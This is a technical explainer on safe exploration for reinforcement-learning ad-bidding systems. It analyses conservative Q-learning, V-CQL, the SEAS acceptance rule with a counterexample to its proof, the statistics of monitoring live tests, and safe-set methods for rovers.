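In each round of exploration, the platform records bids from a narrow band around the safe policy's choices. The next policy has to learn from these records, even if the best bid lies outside the band. Ordinary Q-learning performs poorly on such data, so Mou and colleagues use a more conservative method and add a penalty of their own.

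### How a gap in the data becomes a large error

Q-learning adjusts the network's estimate for each recorded bid towards a target, which is the reward the bid earned plus the discounted Q value of the best bid in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a').$$

Nobody knows the true Q values in the next state, so the network uses its own estimates. The maximum covers every permitted bid, including untried ones.

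Suppose the true Q function in some state is $26-2(a-1.2)^2$ and the permitted bids run from 0 to 3. The records contain bids of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with values of 25.82, 25.92 and 25.98. A straight line fits these values to within 0.02. If the network extends that line to a bid of 3, it estimates 27.5, while the true value is 19.5. The maximum then selects a bid of 3, so the target includes 27.5 although no bid is worth more than 26.

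This excess of 1.5 raises the estimates for the previous step, where the network adds a similar error. If every step adds 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the highest estimate in the first of 96 steps is about 93 too high. A learner that acted during training would soon bid 3, see the poor result and correct its estimate, but a learner with fixed records can't try the bid.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested standard algorithms on several Atari video games, using records from a single policy. The algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced the records. Data from a safety zone are only slightly more varied, because every bid is close to one policy's choice.

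One remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that are likely in the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced a method called BCQ, in which a second network learns which actions those are. BCQ did better than the other algorithms in the Atari comparison.

### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a different remedy, usually abbreviated to CQL. It lowers the estimates for untried actions, so that the policy has no reason to choose them. In its most common form, training minimises

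$$w\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\ln\sum_{a}e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(\hat{Q}(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which penalises the squared distance from the target. The two terms in the large brackets are new, and the constant $w$ sets their weight.

The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it lowers all estimates, the highest ones most. In the example, the network rates bids of 1, 2 and 3 at 25.9, 26.7 and 27.5. If these were the only candidates, their shares of the sum of exponentials would be 12%, 27% and 61%, and training would push each estimate down in proportion to its share. The middle term pushes the estimates for recorded bids back up. If the records contain only the bid of 1, its estimate receives a downward push of 0.12 and an upward push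 of 1.

Setting the derivative to zero shows where these pushes balance. For a network flexible enough to fit every bid separately, the result is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=y-w\left(\frac{\rho(a)}{f(a)}-1\right),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is the bid's share of the exponentials and $f(a)$ is its share of the records in that state. Bids that are common in the records gain at most $w$, which was 0.002 in Mou and colleagues' simulation. A bid whose $\rho$ is 500 times its $f$ loses about 1. For a bid with no records there is no balance, and the estimate keeps falling until its share is close to zero. In a real network the fall is smaller, because lowering the estimate for 1.15 also lowers the one for 1.1, where the records resist.

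The 2020 paper proves that this kind of training improves each policy against a lower bound on its value, so mistakes tend to make the policy too reluctant to leave the data. But estimates that are too pessimistic can hide a real improvement. To reduce this pessimism, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) builds the target from several recorded steps instead of one. This moves the estimates towards the value of the policy that collected the data, and the paper proves that the trained policy performs at least as well as that policy.

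### Keeping the shape of an earlier Q function

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training a network, such as its starting weights. Two seeds can produce very different policies from the same records. Ideally, the platform would train several policies and keep the best, but it cannot identify the best one from the simulator's scores, and live tests are slow. A bad seed also affects the next round, because the learned Q function guides exploration.

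Mou and colleagues therefore want training to depend less on the seed. Their method, V-CQL, short for variance-suppressed conservative Q-learning, adds a fourth term to the three above:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,P_{\text{old}})\big],\qquad P(a)=\frac{e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\hat{Q}(s,b)}}.$$

$P_{\text{old}}$ is the same expression for an earlier Q function, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Adding 10 to every estimate leaves $P$ unchanged, so the penalty depends on the shapes of the two functions, not their levels. In the first training, the earlier function is that of the policy already in use. In later rounds, it is the function from the previous round, which stays fixed while the new one trains.

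The penalty is heaviest for new peaks, so it suppresses the false peak at a bid of 3. If the new function gives 60% of the weight to a bid that had 1% before, that bid alone adds 0.6 × ln 60, or about 2.5, to the divergence. A bid that drops from 1% to almost nothing adds close to zero.

The formula doesn't require the penalty to be a parabola. Mou and colleagues chose that shape because they believe the best policy's Q function is nearly quadratic in the bid, and that the earlier function already has this shape. They support this belief with two sets of plots, in which all the curves look roughly like parabolas. One set comes from training in the complete simulated auction, with 90%, 60% and 30% of the day left. The other shows the Q function of a USCB policy at three similar times.

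The USCB plots are weak evidence because the plotted Q function came from the company's faulty simulator. The penalty can also carry the simulator's errors into the first new policy. Mou and colleagues also cite the Lipschitz property, but a V-shaped function can be Lipschitz continuous.

A parabola is easier to justify near the best bid, because most smooth functions are approximately parabolic close to their peak. The assumption must fail far from the best bid. Once a bid is high enough to win every available impression, raising it further changes nothing, so the true Q function becomes flat while a parabola keeps falling.

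If the assumption is false outside the zone, the platform can miss a good bid or deploy a bad one. Suppose there is a second, higher peak at 2.5, where the advertiser starts to win a valuable class of impressions. V-CQL keeps the estimate there low, and exploration never produces a record that would raise it. The platform can deploy a bad bid if the learned parabola peaks outside the zone, at a point where the true function has already dropped. The trained policy will bid there, and the limit on exploration losses does not cover those bids.

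Even when a parabola is the correct model, data from a narrow zone can show which way to move the bid but give little information about how far. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the true function in the example differs by at most 0.01 from a parabola with the same slope at 1.0 and half the curvature, but the true function peaks at 1.2 and the other parabola at 1.4. With a quarter of the curvature, the peak moves to 1.8, where the true value is 0.64 lower than at the safe bid.

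### The full cycle

With these parts in place, the whole method runs as follows:

1. Let the safe policy μ_s bid as usual and keep its records.
2. Train a first policy and its Q function on these records with V-CQL, using the safe policy's Q function as the earlier shape.
3. Build an exploration policy from μ_s and the newest Q function, with the tilted rule inside the zone.
4. Run it in live auctions and keep the records.
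5. Train a new policy and Q function with V-CQL, using the previous round's Q function as the earlier shape.
6. Stop if the Q function has converged. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The published pseudocode has a slip in step 3, which uses a Q function that isn't produced until step 5 of the same round. Step 3 must be meant to use the Q function from the previous round. Mou and colleagues also don't make clear whether step 5 uses only the new records or all of them. They criticise BCQ because it could not reuse data from earlier rounds, which suggests that they use all of them.

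The stopping rule may be unreliable because, if the zone never moves, the new records eventually repeat the old ones and the Q function stops changing, whether or not the policy is good. A live comparison between the newest policy and the previous one is a better test. The Taobao trial included such a comparison, but the cycle does not. The platform must limit the loss from these comparisons separately, because a trained policy can bid outside the zone.

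### Whether the zone should move

Step 3 centres the zone on the original safe policy in every round, so a bad training run cannot move the centre to a worse policy.

A fixed zone permanently restricts what the platform can test. Suppose the best bid is 2 units above the safe one and ξ is 0.5. A fixed zone never includes the best bid. If the platform instead moves the centre to the upper edge after each round, the centre is 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.5 units above the safe bid, and the zone reaches the best bid after the third move.

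If the zone stays fixed while the policies improve, exploration can also fall further below the newest policy. If the newest policy is 4% better than the original, exploration that stays within 5% of the original may be 8.7% worse than the newest policy, which the advertiser could use instead.

Moving the centre without a live test is dangerous because the permitted losses can add up. With an allowance of 5% per round, three moves in a bad direction could leave the centre 15% below the original policy, and exploring around it could lose another 5%. The loss can be larger if the platform set the zone's width for a short window. With γ = 0.99, a zone set for four steps of exploration from midnight is almost 16 times as wide as one set for the whole day. A new centre at the edge of that wider zone would deviate that much at all 96 steps and could lose almost 16 times the allowance.

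The following rule prevents losses from accumulating. First, the platform takes the newly trained policy and cuts off its bids at the edges of a zone whose width is safe for a whole day. This gives a candidate centre whose own test cannot lose more than the allowance. The platform then runs the candidate against the original safe policy, not against the previous centre, in comparable live auctions. Let $g$ be the lower confidence limit for the candidate's advantage in value. The centre moves only if $g$ is at least zero, and the new half-width must satisfy

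$$\xi\le\frac{\varepsilon_s+g}{L_Q\sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2}\gamma^{t}}.$$

The new centre is then at least $g$ better than the original, so exploration around it can lose $\varepsilon_s+g$ and stay within $\varepsilon_s$ of the original. If the allowance is 5% and the test shows an advantage of 3% with a lower limit of 1%, the zone can be 20% wider. If the lower limit is −2%, the centre stays where it is until more data arrive.

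The Lipschitz bound $L_Q$ must hold for the new centre's Q function, so an engineer has to check that the new policy's bids also change smoothly with the budget. Later moves must start from the tested candidate with its cut-off, because the policy has not passed a test without it.

Repeated testing also requires a higher confidence level. If a poor candidate has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance that at least one poor candidate passes in ten tests is up to 40%. A confidence level of 99.5% per test keeps this chance below 5%.

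Such tests take time, so a platform might explore for several rounds between moves. If an advertiser's daily total typically varies by half its average, the platform needs about 20,000 advertiser-days in each group to measure a difference with a standard error of 0.5%. With 1,500 advertisers split into two equal groups, that takes 27 days, about as long as the entire Taobao trial.

### Results over several rounds

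In the simulated auction, the trained policy matched the optimal one in the fifth round. It also collected more value than policies trained with CQL, BCQ or USCB. The optimal Q functions in this simulation were nearly quadratic, so the experiment tested the cycle only in a case where its main assumption is true.

In the Taobao trial, Mou and colleagues compared the policies from four rounds in live A/B tests on 1,500 advertisers. They measured value by the number of purchases. The last column is a separate calculation based on the reported counts, on the assumption that purchases are independent. Real purchases cluster, so the true errors are probably larger.

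| Round | Purchases, earlier system | Purchases, new policy | Gain | Gain over previous round | Standard error of the gain over the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,926 | 42,236 | +3.20% | – | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 6,358 | 6,575 | +3.41% | +0.65% | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 7,432 | 7,697 | +3.57% | +0.47% | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 9,358 | 9,709 | +3.75% | +0.95% | 1.5 points |

The main table of the preprint gives the smaller gains relative to the safe policy, while the complete counts in its appendix give them relative to the previous round's policy. The appendix is almost certainly right, because Mou and colleagues adopted its reading in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference.

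The two counts in the first row also appear in another table in the published version, but there the earlier system is listed as a USCB policy retrained on new data. In that table, the gain over the safe policy is 4.11%. The first row also seems to come from a different test, with 1,600 advertisers over seven days.

The round 0 policy in the table learned only from the safe policy's records, before any exploration, so most of the improvement came from replacing the simulator with real data and V-CQL. The three rounds of exploration raised the gain from 3.20% to 3.75%, a difference well within the margin of error, and did not raise it if measured from the 4.11% figure.

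The trial is good evidence that the new training method beat USCB, but weak evidence that repeated exploration improved the result further. Each gain over the previous round is smaller than its own standard error of about 1.5 points. Compounding these gains with the initial 3.20% implies that the last policy should be 5.4% better than the earlier system, but the direct test found 3.75%. A longer test between the round 0 and round 3 policies would have measured the further improvement directly.

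The advantage over USCB seems to be smaller than the 3.20% in the table. Mou and colleagues trained policies with ten random seeds and tested each one live. Nine did better than USCB and one did worse, with differences ranging from −0.53% to +3.01%. The average gain was 1.27%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The 3.20% is higher than the best of these ten results, so it may partly reflect a lucky seed or a favourable week.

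It is less clear whether the shape penalty reduces the effect of the seed. Across 100 seeds in the simulated auction, V-CQL's results varied much less than those of CQL, BCQ and USCB. Mou and colleagues also report less variation than with CQL for policies trained on real data, but they scored these policies in the simulator whose scores they had found unreliable. They did not repeat the ten-seed live test with CQL.

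They did compare single policies in live tests, where V-CQL won 4.38% more purchases than CQL and 2.81% more than BCQ. V-CQL's count in the comparison with CQL is 42,236, the same as in the table, so both comparisons probably used the same test group. If so, plain CQL won about 1% fewer purchases than USCB, and V-CQL's additions turned that slight loss into a gain.

### Whether later bidding systems explore live

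Most later work on automated bidding has kept offline training and dropped live exploration. The clearest example is *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, of which Mou himself is the lead author. It says that safety concerns restrict learning to a fixed set of records and cites the 2022 paper for this, although the aim of that paper was to show the opposite.

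The newer method, AIGB-Pearl, trains one network, the planner, to write a plan for the whole day's spending. A second network, the evaluator, learns from past days to predict how much value a plan will win. The planner then searches for plans that the evaluator scores highly. "Exploration" here means trying plans on the evaluator, without risking any advertiser's money.

This brings back extrapolation error, since the planner may find a poor plan that the evaluator scores too highly. The remedy is again a Lipschitz bound. If a plan's true value and its score both change slowly as the plan changes, the evaluator's error on a new plan cannot be much larger than its error on similar recorded plans. The Lipschitz constant here limits the evaluator's error on untested plans, rather than the loss from a live experiment as in 2022.

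The bound is looser in practice than it was designed to be. Over 8,000 sampled pairs of plans, the evaluator's constant was 2.2, compared with 1.62 for the true value, and the planner's was 0.56, above its limit of 0.50. The paper treats both as close enough. On recorded plans held back from training, the evaluator ranked about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Those plans came from existing policies, so the evaluator could be less accurate on new plans from the planner.

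In live tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days, AIGB-Pearl increased the value of goods sold by 3.43% over USCB and by 3.00% over DiffBid, an earlier generative method. The gain over USCB is similar to the one from 2022, but the measures and test periods differ, and the paper does not compare AIGB-Pearl with V-CQL. Still, the tests show that a company can obtain a gain of this size without exploring live.

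Other recent papers take the same view of live learning. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) cites the risks and costs of frequent online interaction. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) calls live trial and error infeasible for financial and safety reasons. One exception is a 2024 framework that explores live and adjusts how far it departs from the safe policy.

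*HOBA* (2026) trains a pool of bidding policies offline and uses live learning only to choose among them. This avoids untested bids from a half-trained network, but the system cannot discover a bid that none of its policies would make. *HOBA* also criticises purely offline training because policies trained on old records fail to adapt when market conditions change.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Meta uses conservative Q-learning to adjust a couple of dozen parameters in its production bidding policy, and the training is fully offline. Meta keeps under-trained policies away from live traffic because even slightly poor bidding can cost millions of dollars within hours. The training still requires exploratory data, according to the survey.

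## Watching live exploration and adjusting it

The limit on lost value depends on $L_Q$ and on several assumptions about the market, and nobody can confirm all of them before exploration begins. The operator therefore has to measure the actual loss while the system runs. This requires a control group of randomly chosen users who stay under the safe policy on the same days. Comparing explorers with their own results from the month before would mix the effect of exploration with that of a holiday or a price change.

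The main measurement is each user's total reward per episode, because the safety requirement limits the loss in that total. In bidding, the total is known only at the end of the day, which is too late to catch some failures. *HOBA* warns that unconstrained exploration can exhaust a budget within minutes. A working safety zone prevents this, but a software error could disable the zone. During the day, the operator should also check how far each bid is from the safe bid, and whether an advertiser is spending much faster or slower than similar advertisers in the control group. If a bid falls outside the zone, the system should return that advertiser to the safe policy at once, without waiting for a statistical test.

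### How many users a test needs

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose results vary between users by as much as their mean, so the standard deviation equals the mean. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a 5% drop and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no drop. The number of users in each group is then

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2\,c^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean and δ is the drop. The value 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With $c=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, each group needs about 4,950 users. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many.

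Much of the variation usually comes from lasting differences between users, since a large shop wins more than a small one every day. A paired comparison removes these differences. The operator can match similar users and let one of each pair explore, or let every user explore on some days and follow the safe policy on others. In the second design, half of the users should explore each day, so that a good or bad day for the whole market affects both groups equally.

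| Design | Users needed |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, one day | 4,950 per group |
| Separate groups, seven days, correlation of 0.9 between a user's days | 4,525 per group |
| Matched pairs, one day, correlation of 0.5 within pairs | 2,475 pairs |
| Each user under both policies for one day, correlation of 0.9 | 495 in total |
| Each user under both policies for seven days, correlation of 0.9 | 71 in total |

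A longer test averages out random daily variation but not lasting differences between users, so it helps little until pairing has removed them. The last row assumes that exploration affects every user equally and that random variation on one day does not carry over to the next. A test with 71 users would also be far too small to reveal harm to a minority of users.

### When to narrow, stop or widen

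Exploration may cost something, so a measured loss is not in itself a reason to stop. The operator has to compare it with the allowance. With 4,950 users per group, the standard error of the measured loss is about 2 percentage points. If the allowance is 5%, one reasonable rule for the end of the test is:

| Measured loss | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Widen the zone, if more data would be useful |
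| 1.7% to 5% | Keep the width and continue measuring |
| 5% to 8.4% | Narrow the zone |
| Above 8.4% | Stop exploring and look for the cause |

A measured loss below 1.7% gives 95% confidence that the true loss is within the allowance, and one above 8.4% gives about the same confidence that the true loss exceeds it. The operator should narrow the zone well before the measured loss reaches 8.4%, because a false alarm loses only some information, while a missed breach costs the customers money. If the system narrowed the zone only at 8.4%, it would catch a true loss of 10% about four times in five, but a true loss of 6% only about one time in eight.

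Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of stopping because of luck. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes tests that correct for this. With the O'Brien–Fleming correction and one check halfway through, the excess loss must reach 2.37 standard errors at that check to justify stopping. In the example, this means a measured loss of about 11.7%, because only half the data are in. Operators who want to check continuously can use sequential tests, which keep the overall rate of false alarms below a chosen limit however often they check.

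The safety zone should be widened between rounds of data collection, once the last round's results are complete. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) applies a similar principle to software that recommends products or films. Its basic method requires a lower bound on performance, calculated from recorded data, to stay above a threshold. Because this allows few new actions, the paper relaxes the safety restriction gradually over several deployments.

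### Losses that the average hides

Suppose exploration lowers value by 30% for one in ten advertisers and leaves the others unaffected. The average loss is 3%, so the test above would show the loss to be within the allowance. The method can cause such uneven losses because the same half-width is a much larger relative change for advertisers with low bids.

Adam and colleagues simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants and one check halfway. When the treatment harmed a tenth of the participants and left the rest unaffected, the usual test stopped the experiment less than 20% of the time. This was true even if the harm was as large as a standard deviation, because the average then moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

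Comparing how common large losses are in the two groups is better than looking at the individuals with the worst results, since some users have terrible days under any policy. If 8% of explorers fall more than 20% below their usual results, but only 5% of the control group do, exploration probably accounts for the difference of 3 percentage points. The operator should also report results separately for groups chosen beforehand, such as small budgets, new accounts and each product category.

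Adam and colleagues propose a method called CLASH for cases where nobody thought of the harmed group beforehand. It estimates from each participant's characteristics how likely the treatment is to harm them, then gives those likely to be harmed more weight in the stopping test. Each estimate leaves out the participant's own result, because otherwise bad luck would count as evidence of harm. With enough data, CLASH stops harmful experiments more often than the ordinary test. The operator may be able to return only the harmed group to the safe policy instead of stopping the whole experiment.

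### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $L_Q$ is too low | The loss exceeds the calculated limit, even in a narrow zone | Narrow the zone and recalculate $L_Q$ |
| The safe policy is outdated | The control group declines, or bids near one edge keep beating the safe bid | Test a new centre for the zone |
| Demand or prices shift | Both groups change together | Recount the minimum bids and pause on exceptional days |
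| Explorers change the market | Prices and control results move as more users explore | Reduce the number of explorers |
| A minority loses heavily | Large losses are more common than in the control group | Return that group to the safe policy |

The operator can test $L_Q$ before using the full width. If $L_Q$ is correct, exploring at a quarter of the width can lose at most a quarter of the allowance, or 1.25%. A reliably measured loss above that shows that $L_Q$ is too low while the damage is still small. The test bids should stay at one edge of the narrow zone all day, because the effects of random bids on both sides largely cancel. However, detecting a 1.25% drop takes 16 times as many users as detecting a 5% drop, or about 7,900 if each user spends one day under each policy.

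To tell whether the safe policy is outdated, the operator has to compare the control group with its own past results or with the best possible bids in hindsight. Comparing explorers with the control group cannot show this, since both groups use the safe policy as their reference. If explorers at the upper edge of the zone regularly win more than the control group does, the safe policy probably bids too low for the current market.

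A shift in demand requires a narrower zone only if $L_Q$ rises relative to the total reward. If traffic doubles and the new impressions resemble the old ones, the reward and $L_Q$ both double. An allowance of 5% of the reward also doubles, so the permitted width stays the same. But if competitors' bids move closer together, a small change in the bid affects more impressions without any increase in the total reward, so $L_Q$ rises and the zone has to shrink. Mou and colleagues justify their assumptions on the grounds that the market is stable, so the assumptions are least reliable during a sale or a sudden rush of new advertisers.

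Exploration is harder to monitor when many advertisers explore at once, because they also affect the control group. Mou and colleagues' theory omits this effect because it considers a single advertiser, although 10,000 advertisers collected data in their trial. Suppose exploration lowers the explorers' results by 6%, and the higher prices they cause lower the control group's results by 2%. The comparison then shows a loss of only about 4%, which appears to be within the allowance.

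The platform has so many advertisers that the 10,000 explorers probably had little effect on the whole market, but they could have affected a small product category where many of them competed. The risk is greater if they share a learned Q function, because it can push all their bids in the same direction. To measure the effect, the operator can vary the share of explorers between separate categories and leave some categories entirely under the safe policy.

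### The 2024 criticism of the fixed zone

The main published criticism is in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2022 paper. It argues that safety depends heavily on the radius ξ, which is "intractable to determine", and that the zone restricts good actions as well as bad ones.

The first objection is fair as a criticism of practice in 2022, because the published widths have no derivation. But it is too strong as a criticism of the method, because an operator can estimate the constants from auction records and test them live. The second objection is correct, because a fixed zone excludes a much better bid outside it, however clear the evidence for that bid becomes.

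Li and colleagues also change how the system explores, adding noise to the policy's neural network once at the start of the day instead of adding new random noise to every bid. One advertiser may then bid slightly high all day and another slightly low. Separate noise for each bid seldom has this effect, partly because the policy responds to the cost of a high bid by bidding lower in the next step.

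Most of the altered policies are worse than the original, so training gives the better days more weight. A model first replaces each recorded reward with the expected reward for that bid, which removes some of the luck. If the day's new total is a fraction $A$ above what is normal for that advertiser, the day receives a weight proportional to $e^{A/0.1}$. A day 10% above normal counts 2.7 times as much as a normal one.

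The two changes depend on each other. With both changes, the trained policy performed 7.48% better than the original in a simulated auction. With the new kind of noise but no weighting, it performed 16.10% worse, because it also learned from the many bad days. With the weighting and ordinary noise, it performed only 0.32% better.

### How SEAS decides whether to explore

To limit the loss, Li and colleagues replace the zone with a method called Safe Exploration by Adaptive Action Selection, or SEAS. It needs one or more safe policies $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$, their Q functions, and a level of performance $V_s$ that all of these policies reach. Its only safety setting is ε, the fraction of $V_s$ that exploration may lose. At each step $t$, the system does the following:

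1. It asks the exploration policy for a bid $a_e$.
2. It finds the safe policy that would earn the most for the rest of the day after that bid.
3. It adds this predicted reward to the rewards already collected.
4. It makes the exploratory bid if the sum is large enough, and otherwise makes a safe bid.

The condition for accepting the bid is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{t-1} r_u+\max_i Q^{\mu_i}(s_t,a_e)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,V_s.$$

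Suppose $V_s$ is 200 and ε is 5%, so the day's total should be at least 190. By noon, the advertiser has collected 95. The system adds an exploratory bid's Q value to this amount, regardless of how far the bid is from the safe bid. It accepts a bid with a Q value of 97, because 95 + 97 = 192, but rejects one with a Q value of 93, because 95 + 93 = 188. If the advertiser had collected 105 by noon, the system would have accepted both.

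The formula is consistent only if γ is 1. If γ is smaller, the system has to discount past and future rewards to the same moment, but the published condition does not do this for past rewards.

Li and colleagues claim that the expected reward is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)V_s$ for any exploration policy, with no further assumptions about the system. Their proof divides each day at the last exploratory bid. The rewards before that bid are known, and a safe policy makes all later bids, so the expected reward from that bid onward is its Q value. The system accepted the bid because the known rewards plus the Q value came to at least $(1-\varepsilon)V_s$. Averaging over all days gives the claimed lower bound.

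### Why the proof fails

The proof omits the effect of later rewards on which exploratory bid is the last. The system has more room to explore again after a lucky result, but returns to the safe policy after an unlucky one. The days on which a given bid turns out to be the last are therefore unluckier than average, and the Q value overestimates the return on those days.

An invented two-step example, which checks the theorem and does not come from a published critique, shows the error. The safe policy earns 50 in each step, so $V_s$ is 100, and an ε of 10% requires an average total of at least 90. Exploring in the first step earns 0 or 80 with equal probability, so its Q value is 40 + 50 = 90 and SEAS accepts it. Exploring in the second step always earns 10.

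| First reward | Test in the second step | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 + 10 = 90 | Explore | 90 |
| 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Return to the safe policy | 50 |

The average is 70, below the promised 90, even though every Q value was exact. SEAS uses the surplus from good luck to explore more, so that surplus no longer offsets the losses from bad luck.

Ordinary changes in demand can have the same effect. Suppose the safe policy earns 260 on busy days and 140 on quiet ones, each half the time, for an average of 200. With an allowance of 5%, SEAS rejects all exploration on a quiet day and earns 140. On a busy day, it lets a poor exploration policy reduce the total to 190. The average could fall to 165, a loss of 17.5%. Using a separate $V_s$ for each kind of day would remove this problem, but luck within a day would still cause errors.

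The equation behind the width formula suggests a repair. Instead of counting rewards that may be due to luck, the system can count how much each bid is expected to lose compared with the safe bid. It accepts a new exploratory bid only if the running total, including that bid, satisfies

$$\sum_{u=0}^{t}\gamma^u\left[Q^{\mu_s}(s_u,\mu_s(s_u))-Q^{\mu_s}(s_u,a_u)\right]\le\varepsilon_s.$$

In the two-step example, the first exploratory bid uses up the allowance of 10, so the system always makes the safe bid in the second step and the average is exactly 90.

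*Conservative exploration* requires a learner to stay close to a baseline's performance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that its actual rewards never fall below the baseline's, and warns that a poor policy can lead to states from which even the baseline cannot easily recover.

### What SEAS needs from its predictions

Even with the repair, the system needs the Q values of exploratory bids, for which the safe policy's records contain little or no data. In the noon example, suppose the learned Q function values a bid at 97 when its true value is 85. The system predicts a total of 192 and accepts the bid, but the expected total is 180, a loss of 10% and twice the allowance. SEAS relies on accurate predictions instead of assumptions about how smooth the system is.

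Using several safe policies adds another source of overestimation. If five policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate is 5.8 too high on average.

Li and colleagues suggest either taking the Q function from the network that trained the policy or fitting a new one to recorded data. If the policy learned in a simulator, the existing Q function also contains the simulator's errors. The recorded data includes days with exploration, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes the new Q function's estimates too low, which only makes the test stricter. Their argument holds if exploration earns less than the safe policy, but in some of their experiments it earned slightly more, which could make the estimates too high.

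A safer test would use a cautious estimate. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) covers problems in which an action does not affect later situations, and replaces the unknown average reward with a statistical lower bound. SEAS has no such margin. An operator could add one by subtracting a multiple of the disagreement between several Q functions from the Q estimate, though disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes high-probability guarantees that compare total expected performance over many episodes with the baseline's.

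SEAS also requires a value for $V_s$. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that a company usually has plenty of data on its current strategy and so knows how well it performs. This assumption is reasonable for an established advertiser in a steady market, but not for a new account or after a change in demand.

### Results for SEAS and the fixed zone

In simulation, SEAS kept the measured loss within every limit that Li and colleagues tried. With limits of 40%, 30% and 20%, the losses were 20.2%, 13.7% and 3.9%. With limits of 10% or less, exploration did up to 0.5% better than the safe policy. The error in the proof therefore did not cause a breach in this market with this exploration policy. The tests do not show what would happen with a worse exploration policy or a less accurate Q function.

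A second experiment compared policies trained on data from different methods of exploration, with an allowance of 5%.

| Method | Reward of the trained policy | Gain over the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 594.25 ± 18.28 | +15.16% |
| SEAS | 572.35 ± 20.42 | +10.92% |
| Fixed zone, ξ = 0.1 | 532.91 ± 6.74 | +3.28% |
| Very little noise | 528.07 ± 19.45 | +2.34% |

SEAS clearly produced more useful data than this zone. But Li and colleagues do not report the loss from exploring in the zone, so a wider zone might also have kept the loss within 5%. The experiment used the new kind of noise and moved any bid outside the zone to its edge, instead of choosing bids by the tilted rule from 2022.

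Li and colleagues compared their framework with the complete 2022 method in another simulation. Their framework came close to the best possible policy in about five rounds, while the 2022 method stopped improving early. The 2022 method had done much better in Mou and colleagues' simulation. The new simulation had 30 advertisers instead of 100 and much smaller budgets, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on the market.

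The live test took place on Alibaba's advertising platform. In each of four rounds, 20,000 campaigns collected data for a day, and a ten-day A/B test with 1,500 campaigns then compared the newly trained policy with a fixed one. The total value won was 1.82%, 2.21%, 2.94% and 3.59% higher than under the fixed policy. The steady rise is encouraging, but the paper gives no margins of error. It also does not report how much value, if any, the 20,000 campaigns lost while they explored, so there is no published live evidence that SEAS stayed within its safety limit.

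The fixed zone has the advantage of needing one large enough constant rather than an accurate prediction for each bid. An auditor can also check every bid by comparing two numbers, without having to trust a neural network.

An operator can keep this advantage and still allow some distant bids by replacing the difference between the Q values in the repaired test with $L_Q\,|a_u-\mu_s(s_u)|$. This gives the system a daily allowance of distance from the safe bids. In the worked example for the width of the zone, with an $L_Q$ of 2.99 and no discounting, the allowance is 3.55 units of bid. A fixed zone would limit the distance to 0.037 at each of the 96 steps. A running total would allow three bids a full unit away from the safe bid and leave 0.55 for smaller deviations. Unused distance stays available until the end of the day, and lucky results in the morning do not increase the allowance.

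## When another method of safe exploration fits better

A safety zone limits only the average loss. It doesn't suit a rover that could tip over on steep ground, because the operator has to prevent the accident itself. The choice of method then depends mostly on what the operator already knows, such as where each action leads, how to bring the machine back to rest, or only whether the last action was safe.

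### Extending a map of safe places

Suppose a rover knows where each move will take it, but not how steep the ground is there. It can start on ground known to be safe and use a Lipschitz constant to decide which places it may enter next. Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, and $h$ the lowest permitted margin. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a new state $s'$ is safe whenever

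$$g(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

For example, suppose sites A, B and C lie in a straight line, 1 metre apart. The rover can stand on slopes of up to 30 degrees, so its margin is 30 degrees minus the slope, and $h$ is 0. The slope changes by at most 8 degrees per metre.

| What the rover has measured | Lowest possible margin at B | Lowest possible margin at C | Places it may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 18° at A | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 − 16 = −4 | A and B |
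| Then a slope of 20° at B | 10 (measured) | 10 − 8 = 2 | A, B and C |
| Or instead a slope of 24° at B | 6 (measured) | 6 − 8 = −2 | A and B |

In the last case, C remains off limits even if its slope is only 20 degrees, because the rover has no evidence of that.

Even a place with a safe margin can trap the rover, which might slide down onto a flat ledge and be unable to climb back. Methods of this kind therefore add a place to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the existing set and return through places that are also safe.

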